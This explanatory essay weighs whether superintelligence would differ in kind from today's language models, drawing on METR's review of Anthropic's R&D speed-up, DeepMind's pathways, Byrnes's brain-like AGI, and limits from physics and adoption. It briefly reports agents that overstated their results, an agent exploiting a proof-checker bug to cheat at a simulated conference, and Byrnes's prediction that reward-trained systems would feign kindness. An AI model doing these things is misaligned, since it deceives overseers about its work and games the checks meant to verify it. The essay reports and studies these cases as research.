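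The public part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

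Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of its account called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. It adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a threshold if AI is the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds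 it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Capability comes from training computation multiplied by software, so if only software speeds up, it must improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally, the researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower because he asked what would double research progress without counting growth in computing power, and he did not adjust for easy ideas running out sooner.

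Anthropic's staff estimated in October that AI made them about twelve times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the match may be a coincidence, because the staff gave their estimates as emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

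### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gone through the same one-time change a year later. If AI research assistants had added a second doubling, one might expect the industry's leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

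Anthropic's larger Mythos models may instead have brought a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data well. In that case, growth would still have accelerated, but by less.

If AI assistance caused the faster pace, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, whereas a new training method would raise it once, after which it would stay level or fall as the method matured. One year of data from one company is too little to distinguish a single step up in the growth rate from the start of a continuing rise. METR saw evidence on this point that is not public, so its 80% figure deserves some weight, but METR called that figure substantially uncertain.

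### The fall in OpenAI's prediction error

In November, OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on held-out text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

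The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar errors despite being nearly three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same sharp bend without help from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text.

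Prediction error also leaves out everything that later training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same error but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own error curve, makes the same general point about reinforcement learning. The broad capability indexes have not bent the way OpenAI's errors have. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which prediction error does not measure. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that one stage of training has sped up, but they provide little evidence about the cause.

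### Whether AI can invent the next method

For the loop to run without people, AI has to come up with research ideas as well as carry them out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked AI agents that had never seen it to invent something as good. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. Their best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and they overstated their results in their write-ups.

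In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Together, the two tests covered only one technique and two papers, and the models they used were not the latest by December. Still, the results agree with METR's finding that AI speeds up people's research at Anthropic without yet replacing their judgment.

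In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects this gap to close because a computer can score the results of much AI research. His examples are prediction error on unseen text and how quickly a model masters a new video game. Developers could train AI on such measures much as they have trained it on mathematics. He thinks this could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. A critic he quotes, Cindy Wu, replies that choosing a measure the model cannot exploit is most of the work. Patel's examples measure a finished model well, but a researcher also has to decide which of many ideas deserves a large and expensive training run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions two other possible obstacles, limits on computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments.

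### Forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI and will keep growing, both of which are still disputed.

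Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Patel that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at over 50%. Erdil puts it at 10–20%, even though his median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought that even Erdil's odds were high enough to require a plan.

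## Whether superintelligence would be built like today's models

Most arguments about a software explosion assume that researchers, human or artificial, will keep improving language models, but they might instead replace these models with systems that work differently. That would be the simplest route to a difference in kind, because lessons that depend on how language models work would not apply to the new systems, even if ability had grown smoothly until then.

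### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel. The table shows how much of what people know about current models would probably still apply under each one.

| Pathway | What would probably carry over | What might not |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Network design, training methods, scaling laws | Knowledge of which tasks a model can do |
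| New methods | Whatever holds for any system that learns | Anything that depends on the part replaced |
| Collectives of agents | Knowledge of each agent | Knowledge of how the group behaves |
| Recursive improvement | A lot, if AI mainly improves data and tools | Most of it, if AI redesigns the learning method |

Genewein and colleagues doubt that computing power alone could turn one human-level system into a superintelligence in practice, because the built-in assumptions that let a network learn efficiently also limit what it can eventually learn. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, running orders of magnitude faster, would together form a superintelligence.

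They separate new methods that extend the current approach, such as longer memory, from those that replace it, such as a new training procedure. They expect AGI to need some of the extensions and consider the replacements nearly impossible to forecast.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will come from a replacement for today's language models. He expects that language models will never manage projects such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He states this belief there without defending it.

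Byrnes's main argument is that the human brain proves a better method exists. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. That design fits in the genome, and the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes infers that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning method that nobody has yet worked out. He calls a machine that used this method "brain-like AGI", though it would not be a copy of anyone's brain.

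Byrnes guesses that a machine that had to learn everything for itself could reach human level by training on about one consumer gaming processor. He expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. The machine Byrnes describes would look unimpressive until its method worked, and he thinks anything that could still block superintelligence at that point would also have blocked the first success.

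In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, the post's main critic replied that weaker versions would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models. Language models also have a simple core, which the critic thought would fit into a 30-page guide, yet they took many years of research. Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful alone. A third replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

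How quickly a brain-like system could become strongly superhuman depends largely on how much computing power the first working version needs. The critic estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. If the first brain-like system filled the world's largest cluster, that increase would take about two and a half to four years, with computing power growing fourfold each year. If it ran on one gaming processor, a developer could get the full 300-fold increase the same day by renting 299 more.

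Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the method already. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians failed to prove for many years despite a million-dollar prize. He points out that a proof can take a lot of work to find and still look simple afterwards. He predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools and that people will discover the new method. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that the models are already more than ordinary tools, although the agents in Epoch AI's test fell far short of a method that people had invented.

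### What he thinks would follow for behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that brain-like systems would behave worse because they would get their abilities from a different source. When a certain word comes next in a language model's training text, the model becomes more likely to produce that word in the same situation. People copy less directly. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some.

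He illustrates the importance of imitation with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network has a 10^(−50) chance of writing the proof correctly. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to 30%. Text prediction therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or 95%, slightly less than the 99% Byrnes suggests. The later stages still matter in practice, because without them the model would almost always fail, and with them it often succeeds.

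Byrnes therefore thinks that the friendliness of current models is mostly genuine. Kind people in internet text rarely turn out to be plotting something, so a model that imitates them rarely does either. A brain-like system, by contrast, would get its desires from a reward function, the code that scores what happens during learning. Unless programmers wrote concern for others into that code, he expects the system to treat people as things to exploit, and to act kindly only while that served its own goals. Nobody knows how to write such code. He has some hope because he thinks the human brain contains an equivalent that would take only dozens to hundreds of lines.

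The system would also keep changing its own weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. If a developer established in January that it had good intentions, that finding might no longer hold by June.

Byrnes says he would worry more about language models if reinforcement learning came to matter more in their training. That may already be happening. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, later training stages, often made up of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, and then more. Computing power overstates the influence of these stages, since much of it goes into generating attempts and comparatively little into changing weights. Still, the shift means that language models could come to resemble the system Byrnes describes without anyone inventing a new paradigm.

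### Why DeepMind plans on the current paradigm

Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes that the current paradigm will continue. Samuel Albanie, who worked on that assumption, explained the reasons to Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. The paradigm has produced rapid progress, and its inputs, computing power and research effort, can plausibly keep growing. DeepMind also sees no mature rival paradigm, and any new one would start far behind in expertise and investment. DeepMind looked at evidence for roughly the years to 2030 and expects to revise its plans along the way.

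Albanie defines the paradigm loosely, as learning and search that benefit from growing computing power. Replacing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would not end the paradigm, but uploading human brains would. Byrnes's machine would fit the learning part of this definition, though it would need far less computing power than DeepMind has in mind. So DeepMind could be right that the paradigm will continue, but its safety methods could still fail on a system like the one Byrnes expects.

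Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI predicts what would follow from each action and then plans. Recent theory suggests that the predictor could do most of the predicting and planning, and that a large network trained to predict varied data approximates an ideal predictor.

For example, suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads in a row, the second coin is eight times as likely as the first, so the chance of another head is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. A network that predicts any other figure has a higher average error, so training pushes it towards 94%. Without being told about the two coins, the network learns to predict as if it had worked out how likely each one was. The ideal predictor does the same with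 every possible computer program in place of the two coins, and gives simpler programs more weight.

In the same example, the network does badly if the tosses alternate between heads and tails. It can rule out the always-heads coin, so its training favours an answer of 50% however long the pattern lasts, whereas an ideal predictor would soon spot the alternation.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar risk for language models, the "abstraction barrier". They think a model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Today's models have proved new theorems, but arguably using concepts that people supplied. The DeepMind researchers call the theoretical case for the current paradigm "neither complete nor conclusive".

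### Features that today's models lack

Critics most often say that language models lack three abilities: learning continuously from experience, learning from little data, and planning far ahead. If developers can add these to existing models, superintelligence is less likely to need a new paradigm.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release. The model can then use new information only while that information is in the text it is processing. Further training can store the information in the weights, but often damages older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more. It describes a service that updates an existing model from feedback on its answers and replays stored experiences to make better use of them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites at least six other methods from 2026, including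 one that replays old material on a schedule inspired by the human forgetting curve.

A working method for learning after release would create a new problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is the loss of certification, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside approval applies to one particular set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, but one of the eight steps in its argument is unresolved.

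All this work extends existing language models, as DeepMind's view predicts, but it has not yet solved the problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people.

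Data efficiency shows less sign of progress. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, while Hoffmann and colleagues used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, about ten thousand times as many. Developers have largely worked around the problem by producing more data. For example, a model can use extra computing power to find good solutions, and its successor can then train on them. Training indiscriminately on a model's own output can make later models worse, so developers need some way to select the good output. Sutton and Javed call such synthetic data "a big mistake" because they believe the world is far more complex than any simulator.

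Planning has improved more clearly. METR's time horizons have grown, which suggests that existing models are gradually learning to handle longer tasks, at least where a computer can check the result. Byrnes's *New Version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* still points to large gaps in models' ability to carry out long projects without help.

Even if developers add features gradually, the result could differ in kind from today's models. They might first make reinforcement learning the main source of a model's behaviour, then let its weights change during use, then improve its long-range planning. No single step would look like a new paradigm, but the final system would have the properties that lead Byrnes to expect dangerous behaviour. Lessons from models that mostly imitate people might not apply to it.

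### When a group differs from its members

A group of agents could also be superintelligent, or behave in unfamiliar ways, even if every agent in it were an ordinary model. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AGI systems could form "group agents", such as fully automated companies, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. They draw on work on group decisions by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one kind of case List and Pettit discuss, three agents must decide whether to build a bridge, and agree to build it only if it is both safe and affordable.

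| | Safe? | Affordable? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group builds the bridge if it votes on safety and cost and then draws the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on building, because two of its three members are against it. Someone who knew every agent's opinion could not predict the outcome without also knowing the voting procedure.

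Groups of agents can also solve problems too large for any one agent's memory by dividing them up. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could almost literally talk to every employee.

It is unclear how much AI systems would gain from working in groups. Human groups benefit from diversity as well as numbers, whereas AI groups may consist of near-identical copies. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority of 101 agents with independent errors would be right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies that all made the same errors would still be right only 60% of the time. It is not yet known whether giving copies different instructions can make them diverse enough. So far, AI groups often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

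The DeepMind researchers also want to know which tasks groups of agents do better than single agents, how a group's ability grows with its size, and when running more agents is a better use of computing power than building a larger model. It is also unclear how people could steer such groups or stop falsehoods from spreading through them.

In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Without being told to, other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Testing one agent alone could have revealed the bug, but not the spread of the trick or the boycott. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that the whistleblowers could have contained the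 cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. The same agents might have behaved quite differently as a group under different rules.

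## Limits on what greater intelligence can do

Even a superintelligence built on entirely new principles might have less effect than people expect, if ability beyond the human level is of little use. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways this could happen. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others may be so hard that nothing could do them well. If most important tasks were of either kind, a superintelligence would look like a faster and cheaper version of today's tools.

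### Limits that apply to every machine

Genewein and colleagues list six limits that no superintelligence could escape:

- **Physics:** No signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- **Real time:** Experiments on living things, economies or the weather take as long as they take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them.
- **Physical manipulation:** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
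- **Incomplete observation:** Instruments have finite precision, and a machine cannot use information it does not have.
- **Computational complexity:** For some problems, the work grows so fast with size that no known method can solve every large case exactly.
- **Logic:** No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic also leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms.

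The energy limit allows far more computation than a human brain performs. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre working at the limit could erase about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, each erasing a thousand bits, the data centre could match about 350 billion brains.

The speed of light limits how quickly distant parts of a mind can communicate. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. In that time, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do about 11 minutes' worth of human thinking, so parts that far apart would have to work fairly independently.

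For science and medicine, the need to experiment in real time is probably the most important of the six limits. Greater intelligence cannot make a patient respond sooner, but it can reduce the number of experiments people have to run. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and six years to test on patients. A machine that designed it instantly would shorten the project from eight years to six. If only one candidate in ten passes its trial, though, a company needs ten trials on average for each success. If the machine chose candidates well enough that half passed, the company would need only two.

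### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If e is the initial error and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts

T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

Measuring a million times more precisely makes E/e a million times larger. Since a million is about 2^20, this adds 2 × 20 = 40 days.

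| Improvement in precision | Days added to the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends weather forecasts by another twenty days, however good the instruments already are. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of current weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the location are a better guide. They add that atomic-scale uncertainty sets a minimum error for any instrument.

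A limit of this kind can still be well above what people can do now. If better measurement extended weather forecasts from ten days to fifty, farmers and shipping companies would benefit greatly. A forecaster may also need only a system's statistics, such as how much rain a region usually gets in July, and these are often predictable when the details are not. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

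People can sometimes control a system whose behavior they can't predict far ahead. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will lean a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections, each of which requires a forecast of only a fraction of a second. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence could not always predict how they would respond. But in a conversation it could adjust to each reply, as the person adjusts to the broom.

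### Why worst-case limits seldom rule out a particular feat

Computational complexity, like chaos, can mean that a large increase in computing power brings only a small improvement. If each extra item doubles the work of solving a problem, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Some critics of superintelligence, including Naam, have argued that machines will therefore face much the same limits as people.

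*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer known as Gwern, replies that these barriers usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by using the exact shortest route instead.

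People can also change a problem to suit the machine, for example by painting lines on the floor for a warehouse robot that has trouble finding its way. Complexity theory also leaves out differences in speed between computers that use the same method, though such differences can decide a contest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as their rough methods were better than ours.

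Some of these barriers are also conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to solve a certain family of logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle in the worst case, whatever the method. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it.

The limits of logic also allow particular cases to be solved. No general method can tell whether any given program will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is not easy to tell from their six limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Ruling out a cure for ageing would require showing that every possible treatment runs into one of the limits.

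### AI as a normal technology

Society and the tasks themselves may also limit what greater intelligence can do. The best-known argument of this kind is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, and that its effects will take decades to spread. They apply the word even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

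Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. In their view, humans became powerful by mastering tools, and AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between AI acting alone and trained people who use every tool they have, including AI. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory makes the same point using chess. The rules of chess stop a player from consulting a computer, but no such rule would bind people in a real conflict with an AI system.

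The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence soon, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by comparing intelligence with size. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, the word "intelligence" may be too vague to rank two clever people but still useful for describing a very large gap. This answers the objection that superintelligence is meaningless, but it does not show how much power such a gap would bring.

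The comparison with equipped humans depends on what the human adds. Suppose an AI system makes a decision in one second, and a person needs ten minutes to check it. Together they make six decisions an hour, while the system alone makes 3,600. If one decision in a hundred is a disastrous mistake that the person would catch, the slower pair is better. If mistakes are rare or do little harm, or an opponent can act within seconds, the system alone is better. So the advantage of keeping a person involved should shrink as AI becomes more reliable, except where people want to make the decision themselves.

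### Forecasting as a test of the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are relatively few real-world tasks on which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) says that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would suggest that mathematics is another such task. But in mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check the result. Forecasting world events is a fairer test, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose it themselves.

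Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that good forecasters may be close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that remains after making the best use of the available information. They think that forecasting, unlike chess, does not reward enormous amounts of calculation.

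Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be strange if they had reached the maximum possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the objection misses their point, because they attribute human skill to training and tools, not biology. They also accept that better data can lower the irreducible error.

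Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares people with AI systems, has since provided some evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander used its results to make a rough scale on which an average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. His estimates, some of which are guesses, were 20 for the best general-purpose AI model, 30 for the best AI system built for forecasting, 35 for professional forecasters and 40 to 50 for the best human team.

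By that August 2026 estimate, AI had come close to professional forecasters and was improving rapidly. A score just below the professionals' is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly surpass them, but also with AI passing through the human range on its way to a much higher level. Alexander thinks the next year or two will show whether AI levels off near the best humans, and he puts the chance that it goes far beyond them at about 70%. Comparing AI with people does not by itself show how far either is from the best possible forecasts.

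Alexander also tried to estimate that distance. The case for a low ceiling comes from Daniel Reeves, who helped show in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander replied that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping team spending on players.

World events seem easier to predict than sports. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Compared with always answering 50%, good forecasters lower this error by about 0.04 in the sports data, while professionals on Metaculus lower it by about 0.13.

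Alexander then made three guesses about the highest score AI could reach on his scale. The last column gives the average probability an AI with that score would assign to events that a market put at 50% and that later happened.

| Assumption about AI's lead over the best humans | Highest score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the lead of markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the lead of the best human team over ordinary top forecasters | 65 | 56% |
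| As large as the lead of the best chess play over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

An improvement from 50% to 54% in the average probability given to events that happen is a larger advantage than it sounds. Suppose a market prices 100 questions at 50%, and half of the events happen. A well-calibrated AI might give 64% to 50 of the questions and 36% to the other 50. Of the 50 events that happen, it would have given 64% to 32 and 36% to 18, which averages 54%. Yet it would have favoured the correct answer on 64 of the 100 questions. Even Alexander's lowest estimate therefore leaves room for AI to outperform people meaningfully, though he admits that all three estimates rest on loose analogies.

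A more direct way to look for a ceiling is to compare individual forecasts, because two forecasters who made perfect use of the same information would give the same probabilities. If professionals and AI systems came to score equally but their probabilities typically differed by 20 percentage points, they could not both be at the ceiling. Averaging their forecasts would then lower the Brier score by 0.01, about a thirteenth of what the professionals have gained over always answering 50%.

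### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Complexity theory might seem to support them. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) modelled persuasion as a search for the right information to present. He proved that finding a persuasive message can be as hard as the travelling salesman problem, even though a listener can easily recognise one.

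This has not stopped AI from overtaking human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage largely to the amount of information it delivers in each conversation. That is a difference of degree, and it may even leave people better informed. The result does not directly test the prediction, because changing someone's mind with information is not the same as getting them to harm themselves. But it does show that expert humans had not reached the limit of what is possible in at least one form of persuasion.

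### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit from it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious testing.

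The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have needed long testing mainly because current AI learns inefficiently from data. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less testing on the road. This is a good reply about learning, but regulators might still want evidence from many miles of driving before they trusted such a system.

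The group also argued that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious institutions. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures differ partly because "use" can mean anything from asking a chatbot occasional questions to making it a regular part of diagnosis.

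*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the evidence on adoption supports both sides. People have taken up AI unusually fast, which suggests the barriers are low. But AI has had no visible effect on the economy as a whole, which may mean that adoption is slow, or that businesses are still reorganising and the gains will come later.

The deeper disagreement is over whether a sufficiently capable system could remove the obstacles, for example by redesigning a company's procedures and training its staff. AI Policy Takes' *But AI is Different* objects that if intelligence can remove any obstacle, no evidence about obstacles could count against the theory. A commenter replied that assuming AI will resemble past technologies is just as arbitrary. Asking about each obstacle separately is more useful. A superintelligence could probably write an excellent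 application to a drug regulator, but it could not finish a six-year trial in a week.

Slow adoption would delay a superintelligence's effects on the economy, but it would do little to change how much the system differed from today's models. Developers can use a new model on the day they finish training it. Lessons from earlier models could therefore stop applying inside a laboratory years before most businesses had reorganised around AI.

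Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended their view as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and said he was not losing sleep over self-improving AI. METR's later estimate that AI had caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up makes this exception harder to set aside. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects need not stay gradual.

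### Speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of imminent superintelligence. But he argues that their best arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and its effects more gradual than believers expect. In his view, they do not show that believers are wrong about the direction AI is heading.

This is a fair description of most of the limits above. Chaos restricts how far ahead a machine can predict, and real-time experiments restrict how quickly it can learn, but neither stops its abilities at the human level. The ceiling claim is stronger, since it means that AI will never get far beyond trained people on some tasks. If that proved true of most important tasks, superintelligence as defined here would be impossible. So far, the claim is no more than a possibility for forecasting, and it looks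 wrong for mathematics. Delays from experiments and slow adoption would give researchers more time to find out which lessons about today's systems still held, but would not make those lessons more likely to hold.

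## Whether its actions could be predicted

Researchers might not be able to predict what a superintelligence would do in a given case, even if they knew how capable it was. The best-known argument for this comes from science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay by Yudkowsky, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write down a much cleverer character's plans, an author would first have to think of them. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge applied this idea to forecasting and wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

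Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they could, so they had to give up predicting its exact moves. The argument fails for very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a cleverer player cannot surprise people with a better move.

The argument also depends on people predicting without help. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could often predict its next move by running the copy on the same position, without getting any better at chess.

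### Predicting the result but not the moves

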